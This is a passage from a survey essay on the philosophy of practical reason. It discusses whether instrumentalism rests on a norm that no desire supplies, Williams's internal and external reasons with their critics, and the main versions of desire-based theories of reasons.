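An instrumentalist who finds neither position satisfactory could also give up practical norms altogether. According to *Practical Nihilism*, Korsgaard's argument shows at most that people cannot accept the instrumental principle alone, so they must accept either more principles or none. Korsgaard assumes that having none is not an option, but *Practical Nihilism* argues that it is. If that is right, she still has to show why an instrumentalist should accept principles about ends instead of abandoning the one about means.

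## Does instrumentalism rest on a norm that no desire supplies?

The wide-scope principle applies to the thesis writer whether she loves her subject or hates it, and even if she doesn't care about being means-end coherent. Yet instrumentalists commonly object to moral requirements because moralists apply them to people who don't care about morality. Their critics reply that instrumentalists already accept one norm that holds whatever a person wants, so they have no general objection to other such norms.

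This charge differs from Korsgaard's argument that there can be no required means without required ends. Even if she was wrong, instrumentalists would still have to explain where the instrumental principle gets its authority.

### Hampton's charge

The fullest statement is in Jean Hampton's posthumous book *The Authority of Reason* (1998). Hampton argues against philosophers and social scientists who think a scientific account of the world has no place for objectively authoritative reasons. They accept only reasons that work through a person's contingent desires, and assume that instrumental reasons are of this kind.

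Suppose a beekeeper intends to keep her bees alive through the winter and knows they will starve unless she feeds them, but she doesn't feed them. We say that she ought either to feed them or to give up that end. This "ought" applies to her because she has the end, but it isn't one of her desires, and it applies even when her desires are not moving her to act. Hampton argues that its authority is therefore of the same kind that Kantians claim for moral commands. Someone who finds that authority too strange to believe in when the command is "help the drowning" should find it just as strange in the beekeeper's case.

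In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay points out that a standing desire to take the means to one's ends would be contingent, even if everybody had it, perhaps because of evolution. If the requirement to take those means depended on this desire, anyone who lacked the desire would be free of the requirement, which hardly anyone who believes in the requirement accepts.

It is less clear how much the charge proves. An instrumentalist can still say that the instrumental principle requires only coherence, much as logic does, and that she has seen no good argument for norms that prescribe particular ends. This seems a reasonable position, but once she accepts one norm that doesn't depend on desire, she can no longer argue that morality must be an illusion because the scientific view of the world includes no authority independent of desire. Hampton thinks that argument fails anyway, because accepting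 the scientific view also involves an appeal to objective authority.

### Finlay and the norm nobody can break

Finlay accepts Hampton's conditional but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that there is no instrumental norm of reason, because no norms are independent of desire. On his view, such a norm would have to pass two tests. Anyone using her reason must be able to see that it is reasonable to expect people to comply with the norm, and it must be possible to violate it. He then improves the norm step by step.

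1. *You ought to do whatever is a means to something you desire.* This would require superhuman feats, means you have never heard of, and every alternative means at once.
2. *You ought to do what you believe is the only means open to you.* A man wants to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary, and he can get one only by stealing it. He should surely give up the idea.
3. *You ought to try to take that means or stop desiring the end.* Someone who values world peace may believe that only the slaughter of half the world's population would bring it about. It is unreasonable to demand that she stop valuing peace, and she may be unable to.
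4. *You ought to intend that means or stop intending the end.*

The fourth version, in effect the wide-scope principle, passes the first test, but Finlay thinks it fails the second. To intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about, so whoever intends an end already intends to do whatever is necessary for it. It doesn't immediately follow that she intends the particular action she believes necessary, because someone can intend an action under one description without intending it under another. For example, a man who wants to spot a kitten in a dark room believes that he must turn on the light. He knows that this will startle the fish, but he doesn't intend to startle the fish.

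Finlay answers that turning on the light is a special case, because the man believes it will enable him to see the kitten. On Finlay's account, to intend something is to be disposed to keep deliberation directed at it. If the man's deliberation is directed at spotting the kitten, and he thinks he can spot it only by turning on the light, he will direct his deliberation at turning on the light too. If he doesn't, he never intended to spot the kitten.

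The usual counterexample is a smoker who has resolved to quit but lights a cigarette. He could smoke this one and still quit tomorrow, though, so abstaining now isn't necessary for his end. Suppose instead he resolves at noon never to smoke again, and lights up at one o'clock. Finlay says he can't imagine the man still intending never to smoke after noon. The man may have given up his resolution, replaced it with a resolution to make this cigarette his last, or told himself that it isn't noon yet in some other time zone.

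If this is right, the instrumental norm seems undeniable only because nobody can disobey it. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, illustrates such empty authority with the king in *The Little Prince*, who claims that even the sun obeys him but consults an almanac before commanding it to set. Hubin doubts, though, that the possibility of violation is exactly the right test of authority. In Milgram's obedience experiments, volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks, but the shocks weren't real. A volunteer who refused to press the button because one must not harm innocent people was following that principle, even though he had no way of breaking it. Hubin thinks the king's real fault is that he fits his orders to what will happen anyway. Finlay could probably accept this, since the volunteer at least *thought* he could do harm,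 whereas nobody who understood Finlay's argument would think they could violate the instrumental norm.

The thesis writer is harder for Finlay to explain away. He has to say that she no longer intends to finish by June, yet she may still be turning down summer work because of the deadline and sincerely telling her supervisor that she will meet it. Finlay concedes that people have intentions they aren't thinking about, and that strong emotion can make them overlook these. He suggests that this may be a failure of memory, or that strictly speaking the person doesn't have the intention at that moment. The second suggestion seems to imply that a sleeping surgeon doesn't intend to operate in the morning.

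Finlay's argument also has a gap, which he acknowledges in a footnote. It covers only necessary means, but choosing a worse means over a better one for no reason may be irrational too. A man who wants to get home as early as possible can apparently take the slow bus, knowing that the fast one is leaving from the next stop. Finlay says he would extend his argument to such cases but doesn't do so there.

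Finlay still has to account for ordinary advice about means, which he does by making every "ought" relative to some end. Someone watching a crime documentary may exclaim that the murderer should have used a gun. She is judging the murder by the murderer's purposes, without supposing that reason commanded him to use one. Finlay can also still call some actions irrational. A footballer who commits a foul in a rage and so loses the match for his team is irrational in the sense that he acts on a fleeting desire against his stable ones.

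Finlay's position preserves the idea that all norms depend on desires, but it does not help a strict instrumentalist, who needs an instrumental norm to claim that it is the only one. Hampton's charge still applies to anyone who thinks people really ought to be means-end coherent.

### Ends as brute facts

Hubin goes on speaking of instrumental reasons and lowers the expectations people have of them. He starts from three claims that instrumentalists seem to accept:

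- Practical reason endorses things only because they serve an agent's ends.
- An end can pass on a reason only if there is a reason for the end.
- Nobody can rationally assess final ends in themselves.

Together these claims imply that practical reason endorses nothing. Hubin rejects the second, and he uses a dispute in the philosophy of law to explain how. Hans Kelsen held that a law is valid if a more basic law authorises it. That raises the question of what makes the most basic law valid, and Kelsen could only say that lawyers presuppose its validity. H. L. A. Hart thought the question was a mistake, because "valid" means that a law satisfies the basic rule that a society accepts for identifying its laws. The rule itself is therefore neither valid nor invalid. Hart compared it to the standard metre bar in Paris. The bar was the final test of whether something was a metre long, so it made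 no sense to worry that people were merely assuming it to be correct.

Hubin likewise treats final ends as brute facts about a person's psychology, neither advisable nor inadvisable in themselves. On his view, an action's being "rationally advisable" consists only in its standing in the right relation to those facts. He thinks the norm is groundless, as his title says, and that it needs no ground.

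The drawback is that this kind of advice doesn't settle what to do. A person can have a legal reason to do something and correctly regard it as unimportant. Similarly, Hubin would urge people with the Nazi party's basic values to act against what he counts as their reasons. He answers Hampton by not claiming the objective authority that she says instrumentalists need.

But a moralist can likewise say that "morally advisable" just means suitably related to everyone's interests, and that this standard needs no further ground either. Hubin can reply that an agent has a special relationship to a standard constructed from her own values, which is true and helps to explain why she usually cares about it. He allows that there are many other ways to evaluate actions and denies only that they are evaluations of rational advisability. The disagreement then starts to look like one about which evaluations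 to call "rational".

### The tortoise

In *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997), James Dreier accepts that no desire could supply the norm about means and ends, but argues that this norm is special in a way that moral norms are not. His argument adapts Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*.

Carroll's Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are both equal to the same thing, but he doesn't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that *if* those two premises are true, then the sides are equal. The Tortoise grants this as a third premise and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles needs a fourth premise connecting the first three to the conclusion, then a fifth, and so on forever. The usual lesson is that drawing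 a conclusion is different from accepting one more premise.

*Why Humean constructivists should become Kantian constructivists* (De Maagt 2019) quotes a practical counterpart, an imaginary conversation by James Skidmore. On a Friday afternoon, a man says he intends to spend the weekend at the ocean. He knows the last bus leaves in an hour and there is no other way to get there, but he hates buses, so he isn't taking it. When his friend asks how he can still intend to go, he doesn't see the point of the question and keeps talking about how wonderful the beach will be.

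Suppose we give this man another desire, to do whatever is instrumentally rational. Catching the bus would then serve two of his ends. But he isn't moved by the fact that an action serves his ends, so he still doesn't catch it. A third desire, to act on the second, wouldn't help either, just as a fourth premise doesn't help persuade the Tortoise.

Dreier concludes that nobody can give such a man a reason to do anything. But we can often give a reason to someone who doesn't care about etiquette, by pointing out that he will lose his job if he is rude. If there is nothing like that to point out, he can sensibly ask what reason he has to be polite. Asking for a reason to take the means to one's ends makes much less sense, since only someone who already does so could use the answer. This is the principled difference between instrumental and moral norms that Hampton thought instrumentalists lacked.

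Peter Railton uses a similar regress more broadly in *How to Engage Reason* (2004). If responding to a reason always took a prior decision to treat it as a reason, that decision would have to respond to a reason too, which would take another decision. So people must respond to some reasons without first deciding to. In this broader form, the regress doesn't favour the instrumental principle in particular, because a Kantian who accepts a moral law must also, at some point, apply it without a further decision.

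Railton's broader use of the regress helps show the limits of Dreier's argument. The man who won't catch the bus also couldn't act on a moral reason to send money to flood victims, because he would never fill in the form. It doesn't follow that this moral reason comes from the norm about means, or from any desire of his. Similarly, a person with no memory couldn't keep promises, but memory isn't what makes promises binding. Means-end reasoning may be necessary for responding to reasons without being the source of all of them.

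It may not even be indispensable for all of them. If someone tells a man "You're standing on my foot", the man can simply lift his own foot. A Humean will say he lifts it as a means to ending the other person's pain, but a value-based theorist can say he responds directly to the pain. The regress doesn't show which of them is right.

### Is instrumentalism the default view?

Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), called instrumental rationality the default theory because everyone who discusses rationality can take it for granted, whatever else they believe. He also thought it doesn't seem to need justification, while every other theory does. If he is right, instrumentalists don't have to answer Hampton.

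Thomas Schmidt replied in *Instrumentalism about Practical Reason: Not by Default* (2016) that instrumentalism is not a weaker view than its rivals. This seems right, because instrumentalism and its rivals all accept the instrumental principle, but instrumentalism adds that there are no other principles. Instrumentalists may have to defend that further claim. Nozick himself left open whether instrumental rationality is the whole of rationality.

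Kantians and instrumentalists may not share the same principle. A Kantian can accept the wide-scope version, but an instrumentalist who wants the principle to supply *reasons* for taking the means to our ends needs a stronger one, which many of her opponents reject.

If we should by default prefer the view with the fewest norms, we should prefer the view that there are none, which *Practical Nihilism* treats as a real option. Korsgaard argued that a nihilist about practical reasons can raise any of the instrumentalist's objections to Kantian norms against the instrumentalist's own norms.

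### Street's constructivism

Sharon Street's work suggests another source for the instrumental principle. Constructivists like Street think things are valuable only because creatures value them. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, quotes the constructivist formula that a thing is valuable if its value follows from the point of view of a creature who already values things. Kantian constructivists think some moral values follow from every such point of view. Street, a Humean constructivist, thinks what follows depends on what each agent already values.

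Street holds that the instrumental principle is part of what it is to take oneself to have a reason. Suppose the thesis writer claims to have conclusive reason to finish and is fully aware that she can finish only by writing, but denies she has any reason to write. According to Street, she doesn't really think she has conclusive reason to finish. This resembles Finlay's claim about intention, but Street leaves more room for mistakes, because people are often not fully aware of what their own values require. On this view, the principle needs neither a desire nor mind-independent moral facts to support it.

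Street poses a dilemma for Kantians, who claim that every agent must value certain things. If this claim is a truth about reasons that holds independently of what anyone values, the Kantian has become a moral realist. If it is true only by definition, like "to be a parent, one needs to have children", it gives nobody a reason to do anything.

De Maagt thinks there is a third possibility, that some things are necessary means to any end. Nobody can play chess, study philosophy or start a family without being alive, and even someone who commits suicide must be alive to do it. So by the instrumental principle, everyone who acts has a reason to want to be alive, whatever her ends. De Maagt calls this a *categorical instrumental reason* and uses it to pose a dilemma for Street in turn. If she denies that the instrumental principle has authority, her own constructivism collapses into scepticism,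 but if she accepts it, she has no grounds for rejecting Kantianism.

Street seems able to answer both halves of this dilemma. Finlay's position shows that someone can reject any instrumental norm of reason and still make sense of what people ought to do relative to their ends. Street can also accept the instrumental principle and everything de Maagt derives from it, because he derives very little. He admits that his argument gives a person bent on suicide a reason to stay alive only long enough to carry it out. He hopes to show that other things, such as a certain amount of freedom, are also necessary means. But a tyrant who needs his own freedom to pursue his ends doesn't therefore need his subjects to have theirs, and de Maagt agrees that moving from what an agent must value for himself to what he owes others requires a separate argument. The conclusion Street denies is the moral one,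 so she can remain a Humean until someone supplies that argument.

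## Do an agent's reasons depend on what already moves it?

Street claims that what people have reason to do depends on what they already value. Bernard Williams had defended a similar view in 1979. In *Internal and external reasons*, he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to do it by deliberating from what already moves her. But he denied that every desire gives a reason, and he thought deliberation involved much more than finding means to an end.

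Williams distinguished two interpretations of a statement like "There is a reason for her to leave". The statement is false on the internal interpretation if leaving would serve none of her motives, but it can be true on the external interpretation whatever her motives are.

### From desires to reasons

On the simplest internal view, a person has a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of her desires. Williams called this the "sub-Humean model", because he thought Hume's own view was more complicated. The model is wrong because a desire gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong about what would satisfy it. For example, a man who wants gin and mistakes petrol for it has no reason to drink the petrol.

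Williams also thought that desires, in the ordinary sense, were only part of what moves people. A person's *motivational set* includes her loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotional reaction, none of which has to be selfish. The set doesn't automatically include her needs. Williams accepted that a man who needs medicine has no internal reason to take it if he would have no interest in his health even after deliberating with all the facts. He added that we seldom know this about anyone. When we tell a man who seems not to care about his health that he has a reason to take his medicine, we usually assume that at some level he wants to be well.

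Suppose Martin's wife, Elsa, died last year. He wants to honour her memory but doesn't know how. He also wants to visit his brother in Canada, dislikes meetings, and has long wanted to live by the sea for its own sake. When he imagines a winter alone by the sea, he finds he no longer wants to live there. He then asks himself what honouring Elsa would consist of. She ran the village choir for twenty years, and it will close unless someone takes over, so he decides that keeping it going would honour her better than a plaque. He finds that this matters more to him than avoiding meetings, and that he can visit his brother after the Christmas concert. He concludes that he has a reason to take over the choir.

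Each step is a kind of deliberation that Williams described. Martin has used his imagination to test a desire, worked out what would constitute an end, weighed two conflicting concerns and put two projects in order. If he wrongly believed that the choir had already closed, he could still have a reason to take it over and not know it. Williams required only that the unknown fact be fairly closely relevant to what the person is doing.

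Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, quotes a later paper in which Williams said that a person has a reason to do something only if a "sound deliberative route" leads to it from the motivations she already has.

### Why this isn't narrow instrumentalism

A narrow instrumentalist thinks that practical reasoning takes final ends as fixed and looks for means to them. Williams thought that merely discovering that one thing causes another isn't practical reasoning, a point he credited to Aurel Kolnai, who wrote *Deliberation is of Ends*. Kolnai and David Wiggins, whom Williams also cited, argued that people often have to specify vague ends, which fits Martin well. Until he knew what honouring Elsa would consist of, he had no definite end to find means to.

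Martin also lost a final end by thinking about it. Williams held that imagination can create desires as well as remove them. Martin might picture the rehearsals and find that he would enjoy conducting for its own sake.

An instrumentalist could try to fit all this into her view. She could count running the choir as a means to honouring Elsa, if "means" includes whatever an end consists of. If she accepts Fehige's account of ends, she could add that living by the sea was never one of Martin's final ends, because picturing it vividly didn't please him. His choice between honouring Elsa and avoiding meetings is harder to treat as a choice of means. Williams denied that weighing two concerns requires a single thing that both supply in different amounts, so Martin need not have a further end that his choice serves.

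At the end of his essay, Williams concluded that some notions of rationality go beyond means and ends, but that none makes what is rational for a person entirely independent of her existing motivations. So he agreed with instrumentalists that reasoning has to start from what a person already cares about, but he thought it could change those concerns.

### Owen Wingrave

Williams took his example of an external reason from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life. Suppose his family tell him that there is a reason for him to enlist. They wouldn't take this back even if they learned that he could never reach the decision to enlist by deliberating from his present motivations, so they must mean it in the external sense.

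Most philosophers who believe in external reasons would probably say that the Wingraves are mistaken about Owen. Williams replied that these philosophers still have to explain what the family's claim means, since it should mean the same whether it is true or false. He thought the claim could support a charge of irrationality only if it implied that Owen would want to enlist if he deliberated rationally, and the Wingraves almost certainly don't mean that.

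A value-based theorist can answer simply that the Wingraves mean that family honour counts in favour of Owen's enlisting, and that they are wrong because it doesn't. This answer doesn't define "counts in favour of", but many philosophers doubt that anyone can define it in simpler terms.

### The argument against external reasons

Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, sets out the argument that most readers have found in Williams:

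1. A consideration is a reason for someone to act only if believing it could motivate her to act.
2. Believing it could motivate her only if something in her motivational set would bring this about.
3. If the consideration is an external reason, nothing in her motivational set would bring this about.
4. So there are no external reasons.

The first premise is hard to deny if "could motivate her" means that it would motivate her if she were ideally rational. But the second premise is then doubtful, because an ideally rational version of her might have concerns she now lacks, such as a concern for other people's pain. If the phrase instead means that it would motivate her after sound deliberation from her actual motivations, people who believe in external reasons will reject the first premise, since they think people can have reasons they couldn't reach in this way.

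"Motivational set" is ambiguous too. If the set contains only desires and similar attitudes, the second premise assumes the Humean theory of motivation. Even if that theory is true, deliberation might produce a new desire that doesn't derive from any old one. If the set includes every disposition to respond to a belief, the second premise is trivial. An external reason is then one that a person has no disposition to respond to, and few philosophers want to defend such reasons.

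In *Are External Reasons Impossible?*, Cohon (1986) attacks Williams's claim that only something that motivates a person can explain what she does intentionally. She describes a man who packs his lunch every evening and does so tonight out of habit, although he plans to eat in a restaurant tomorrow. He packs it on purpose, but doing so serves none of his aims. Williams could reply that his claim concerns only people who act for a reason, and that the man doesn't. Cohon's other objection is more serious. If Williams assumes that a consideration can explain an action only with the help of an existing motivation, he has already assumed that external reasons fail his test.

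### Finlay's reading

Finlay thinks Williams intended a different argument. Williams allowed that a belief might motivate by itself, whereas the usual reading has him assume that all motivation comes from prior desires. On Finlay's reading, Williams started from a view about what the word "reason" means. Donald Davidson had argued in 1963 that the reasons that justify an action are explanations of it in terms of the agent's beliefs and desires. Williams adapted this idea to exclude mistakes, and the argument then runs roughly as follows.

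1. To believe that a fact is a reason for you to act is to believe that it explains why you would be motivated to act if you deliberated soundly.
2. A reason *for you* must be one that you could discover by deliberating, so you must be able to believe in it truly and with good grounds.
3. An external reason would explain your motivation independently of anything in your motivational set.
4. You can't have good grounds for believing in such an explanation, because evidence about what would motivate you has to include facts about your own psychology.
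5. So there are no external reasons.

Owen might come to believe that his family's military tradition is a reason to enlist, and this belief might lead him to enlist. This looks like a counterexample to Williams on the usual reading, but it isn't one on Finlay's, because the effect of the belief doesn't show that the belief is true. If Owen tends to do whatever he believes he has reason to do, then coming to believe he had reason to become a monk would have led him to become one.

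This reading makes better sense of the text and makes the argument less dependent on a theory of motivation. But Finlay doesn't endorse the argument, and he thinks its first premise is probably the weakest. Even if a reason is some kind of explanation, it may explain why acting would be good rather than why the person would act. A value-based theorist would prefer that account, and Williams's argument doesn't rule it out.

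### Korsgaard and McDowell

In *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), Christine Korsgaard argued that doubts about whether reason can motivate people depend on doubts about what reason requires. If reason requires everyone to care about other people's suffering, then someone who is unmoved by it shows only that he isn't fully rational. We need to know what rational deliberation includes before we can tell what it could lead people to do.

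Williams largely agreed. As Finlay reports, he accepted that if everyone has a capacity for practical reason that, properly exercised, would lead them to respond to some consideration, then everyone has an internal reason to act on it. He even thought that Kant believed only in internal reasons. So Williams's thesis refutes Kant only if combined with the further claim that sound deliberation includes correcting one's factual beliefs and reasoning, but not any particular moral or prudential concerns.

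Williams defended this further claim by saying that anyone who deliberates already has an interest in being correctly informed, whereas a philosopher who builds morality into rational deliberation "cannot get that conclusion for nothing". Sobel replies that Williams doesn't argue for the interest in being informed either. He adds that this interest wouldn't prove Williams's claim, just as sound deliberation wouldn't have to take place in front of a great painting even if all rational people wanted to look at great paintings.

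John McDowell objected in 1995 that people may come to see reasons through something more like conversion than deliberation. For example, a man who has always found his neighbours tedious might spend a winter nursing one of them and afterwards see their troubles as reasons to help. He may not have reached this view by reasoning from anything he cared about before. McDowell would say that the man had these reasons all along but was in no position to see them.

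Williams had already conceded that no sharp boundary separates rational thought from inspiration and conversion. He denied that the man had the reason beforehand if no deliberation could have led him to it. In reply to McDowell, he insisted that a statement about someone's reasons should be about that person in particular, and not merely apply a general judgement about how people ought to be. But the Wingraves' moving speeches might convert Owen too, and McDowell presumably wouldn't say that they had helped him see matters correctly. To distinguish the two conversions, McDowell has to appeal to what a virtuous person would care about. His objection succeeds if we can know that independently, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that there are such standards.

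### Reasons that can't motivate

Sobel agrees with Williams that a person's reasons depend on her motivations, but he rejects the requirement that a reason must be able to explain an action. If the requirement means only that the consideration could motivate her in some possible situation, it excludes almost nothing, since brain surgery might give someone an interest in counting blades of grass. If it means that the consideration could motivate her after sound deliberation from her present motivations, it merely restates Williams's thesis.

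Sobel also thinks the requirement is false. Suppose people who try a certain unusual taste are glad they did but never want it again. Someone who knows the taste would recommend it to her earlier self, but she wouldn't be moved to try it now. Her earlier self couldn't act on what the taste is like because she didn't know. She still seems to have had a reason to try it, one that depends on what she would be glad to have tasted.

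Sobel therefore thinks a desire-based theory should base a person's reasons on what a fully informed version of her would advise her actual self to do, rather than on what would motivate the informed version. If so, some reasons that depend entirely on a person's desires count as external on Williams's definition.

Brunero's *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons* discusses a similar case from Mark Schroeder. Nate loves surprise parties but can't stand them if he knows about them in advance. An unsuspected party is waiting for him in the living room. This seems to be a reason for him to go in, but he can't act on it, because learning about the party would spoil it for him. Defenders of Williams's condition may say that Nate only has a reason to be glad if he happens to go in. Brunero compares him with Kate, who would enjoy the party even if someone spoiled the surprise. If both walk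 in unsuspecting and have a wonderful time, it's hard to believe that only Kate did what she had reason to do.

Brunero's comparison seems right about what would be best for Nate and what an informed friend would want him to do. Williams could still say that he was interested in reasons people can use when deciding. That narrower thesis would leave room for other reasons that nobody can use in this way.

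### What makes deliberation sound?

Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, argues that Williams's position undermines itself whether or not the standards for sound deliberation depend on a person's present desires.

If sound deliberation depends on which principles of deliberation an agent wants to follow, someone who wants to follow an inconsistent principle, such as maximising and minimising happiness at the same time, would be deliberating soundly. If it depends on which methods would satisfy the agent's desires, she might count as deliberating soundly when she misapplies a principle and gets lucky. But if it doesn't depend on her desires at all, Lillehammer thinks she has reasons to deliberate in certain ways whatever she wants. Because deliberating is an action, these would be external reasons for action.

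The second half of the argument overlooks the possibility that a standard for good deliberation may apply to everyone without giving everyone a reason to meet it, as Foot pointed out about etiquette. Williams could use the standard to define which reasons people have without claiming that anyone has a reason to deliberate. He would still have to explain why this standard defines people's reasons when one that included kindness would not.

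Brunero considers several newer arguments for Williams's conclusion and thinks none gives us enough reason to accept it. Alan Goldman argues that actions aim at satisfying desires, much as beliefs aim at truth, so reasons for action indicate how to satisfy desires. Brunero gives the example of once kicking his garage door in frustration. The kick satisfied the desire that prompted it, but he had more reason to walk away. Goldman can say that actions aim to satisfy a person's desires as a whole, but it isn't obvious that Brunero's kick had that aim.

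Julia Markovits argues that reasons for belief mostly depend on what a person already believes, and that reasons for action depend in the same way on what she already desires. Brunero describes a doctor who prescribes a harmful drug because she didn't check the patient's chart for allergies. She had reason to believe that the drug would harm him, even if none of her existing beliefs supported that conclusion. Her ignorance would have excused her if she had checked thoroughly and the allergy had been undetectable, but she would have had no such excuse if she had known about the allergy and not cared.

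### The cruel husband

Williams later described a man who treats his wife badly and whose motivational set contains nothing that could lead him, through deliberation, to treat her better. On Williams's view, the man has no reason to be nicer to her. Many people find this hard to accept, since her misery seems to be an excellent reason.

In his 1979 essay, Williams answers the worry that we could then say nothing against such people. He said we can call them inconsiderate, cruel or selfish, and say that things would be much nicer if they changed. But he thought that anyone who insists such people have an external reason wants to accuse them of irrationality, and that this accusation is "bluff". He later agreed with McDowell that he had been wrong to put so much weight on the word "irrational".

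A value-based theorist need not call the husband irrational either. She can say that he, like the madman with his button, is coherent but has good reason to change.

Kate Manne defends a view like Williams's by connecting reasons with the practice of reasoning *with* people. An ideal adviser who respected the husband's right to make his own decisions wouldn't keep pressing a consideration she knew would never persuade him. Brunero answers that we also reason *about* people. Two friends can list the pros and cons of a third friend's going to a certain university without asking which considerations would sway him. Similarly, the wife's misery can be a reason for the husband to change even if telling him so is pointless.

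### What the thesis is for

Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, argues that Williams can't have meant his thesis as a test to apply when deciding what to do. Such a test would require a considerate husband to check that he cared about his wife before concluding that he had a reason to help her. In other work, Williams criticised *moral self-indulgence*, in which people act out of concern for their own image as kind or honourable. He also thought that moral philosophy should fit the way people experience moral decisions, and they usually think about the other person.

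Queloz answers that deliberation can express a person's motivations without mentioning them. He compares motivations to eyes, which we need in order to see but which don't appear in what we see. Martin can simply think that the choir was Elsa's life's work, without thinking "I am loyal to Elsa, so I have a reason to save her choir". Williams made a similar point in 2001, and it is in tension with Finlay's suggestion that people discover their reasons partly from evidence about their own psychology.

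On Queloz's reading, the thesis belongs to what Williams called the "ethnographic stance", in which someone tries to understand other people's outlook sympathetically without necessarily sharing it. The thesis explains why certain considerations make sense to a person as reasons, but doesn't determine which ones she should accept. This raises the worry that someone who accepts the explanation will lose confidence in her own moral convictions. Queloz argues that Williams eventually found a kind of explanation that can strengthen that confidence.

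The thesis can also affect how people talk to someone whose motivations differ from theirs. Queloz discusses Williams's suggestion, developed by Miranda Fricker, that telling a man he has a reason to do something may help make it true. If the cruel husband wants the speaker's respect, hearing that he has a reason to treat his wife better may lead him to start caring how he treats her. If he doesn't care what anyone thinks of him, he may have no motivation that the remark could appeal to.

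## Do desire-based theories give the right reasons?

Even if Williams's argument fails, people's reasons for action may still depend on their desires. Philosophers also test the desire-based theory by asking whether it implies that people have the reasons they seem to have.

Mark Schroeder starts from a case that suits the theory well. There will be dancing at a party tonight. Ronnie loves to dance, but Bradley can't stand it. So the fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and a reason for Bradley to stay away. Their reasons seem to differ because of a difference in their psychology.

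### From one case to a theory

Most value-based theorists can accept all of this. They can say that everyone has reason to do what they will enjoy, and that Ronnie will enjoy the party while Bradley won't. On this account, Ronnie's love of dancing matters because enjoyment is worth having. A desire-based theorist has to show that Ronnie's desire explains his reason without appeal to the value of enjoyment, and that other reasons work the same way.

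Schroeder argues for the second claim in *The Humean Theory of Reasons*. Ronnie's reason to go to the party and his reason not to murder are both reasons, so it's natural to look for one explanation of what makes them reasons. Schroeder thinks we should look for it by comparing cases. Someone who wants to know what makes a shape an ellipse should compare ellipses with egg shapes, or she may waste time on roundness, which both have. And if Eve were everybody's ancestor, we couldn't learn what ancestry is by studying her descendants, because we would have nobody to compare them with. A reason that everyone has presents the same difficulty. If Katie needs help, everyone has a reason to help her, so we can't compare people who have that reason with people who lack it. But we can compare Ronnie with Bradley, who lacks Ronnie's reason to go to the party.

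But people's reasons also differ when their psychology doesn't. A woman who promised to drive her friend to the airport has a reason to do so that her neighbours lack, and parents have special reasons to look after their own children. Someone who started from promises might conclude that all reasons come from commitments. Schroeder offers further arguments for starting from psychology but admits that this step is more controversial. There may be no single explanation of all reasons. So the case of Ronnie and Bradley makes the desire-based theory worth exploring, but the theory still has to give plausible results in other cases.

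### Which desires count

Desire-based theorists disagree about which desires give reasons. Hubin, in *Desires, Whims and Values*, describes someone who loves the taste of tripe. If she vividly pictured where it comes from, she would stop wanting it and want never to eat it again, purely out of squeamishness. The main versions of the theory differ on whether she has a reason to order tripe when she sees it on a menu.

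| What gives her reasons | Does she have a reason to order the tripe? |
|---|---|
| The things she actually wants for their own sake | Yes. She wants the taste. |
| What she would want if fully informed | No. She has a reason to avoid it. |
| What a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to do | Perhaps. The informed version is disgusted, but knows that her actual self would enjoy the meal. |
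| What she values | Only if eating tripe serves something she values, such as good cooking. |
| Any of her desires that don't conflict with her values | Yes, unless she values something like not eating animals. |

Many theorists move from actual to informed desires because of cases like Williams's, in which a man wants to drink a bottle of petrol only because he thinks it is gin. Hubin thinks this move is unnecessary, because drinking the petrol would not get the man anything he wants for its own sake. Hubin also objects that full information can remove desires that do give reasons and create others that don't, as it would for the lover of tripe.

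The third version avoids some of this harm. Sobel, who favours it, borrows a wine example from James Griffin. If you were fully informed, you would probably have a refined palate and want expensive wines that now taste to you just like cheap ones. But the expensive wine wouldn't necessarily be any better for you as you are. Your informed self could want it for herself and still advise you to save your money.

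The last two versions deal with desires that people disown, which Hubin calls *alien desires*. In an example from Gary Watson, a squash player who is losing badly feels an urge to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. A defender of the first version can say that the urge gives the player a reason, but that his other reasons heavily outweigh it. Hubin finds it more plausible that the urge gives him no reason at all, however strong it is. Basing reasons only on values gives this result but excludes too much. Walking home in the rain, Hubin might have a whim to take off his shoes and stomp through the puddles. He doesn't *value* splashing in puddles, yet the whim seems to give him a reason if he would sacrifice nothing he cares about. Hubin therefore suggests the last version, in which values give reasons and so do other desires, unless they conflict with those values.

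Hubin admits that he still needs an account of what values are and of what happens when they conflict. Another problem is that any values can screen out desires, even bad values. A father might value toughness above everything and be ashamed of his urge to comfort his crying son. Hubin's theory seems to imply that this urge gives him no reason to comfort the boy. Hubin allows that people can be wrong about what they value, which might help if the father valued tenderness without realizing it. But if he really does value toughness, his urge to comfort his son seems a better guide to what he has reason to do than the value that screens it out.

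### Too few reasons

One objection to desire-based theories is that they allow too few reasons. Suppose that Katie needs help, but Liz doesn't care about Katie, morality, or her own reputation. On every version of the theory, Liz has a reason to help only if helping would serve something she wants or values, or would want if she knew more. It's easy to imagine that it wouldn't, but Katie's need still seems to be a reason for Liz to help.

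Some desire-based theorists accept that Liz has no reason to help and revise their view of morality to fit. Schroeder (2007), in *Slaves of the Passions*, instead tries to show that she does have a reason. He calls his theory *Hypotheticalism*, after Kant's hypothetical imperatives. He replies by rejecting three common assumptions about how desires explain reasons.

Schroeder's first step, in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons* (2007), is to treat a desire as a background condition for a reason, not as part of it. Ronnie's reason for going to the party is just that there will be dancing there, and his liking for dancing explains why this is a reason for him. Similarly, a person has to meet certain conditions to be president of the United States, but those conditions aren't parts of the president. Many philosophers think instead that Ronnie's full reason includes the fact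 that he likes to dance. If they were right, a desire-based theorist could never say that different people share a reason, since each person's reason would include a fact about that person.

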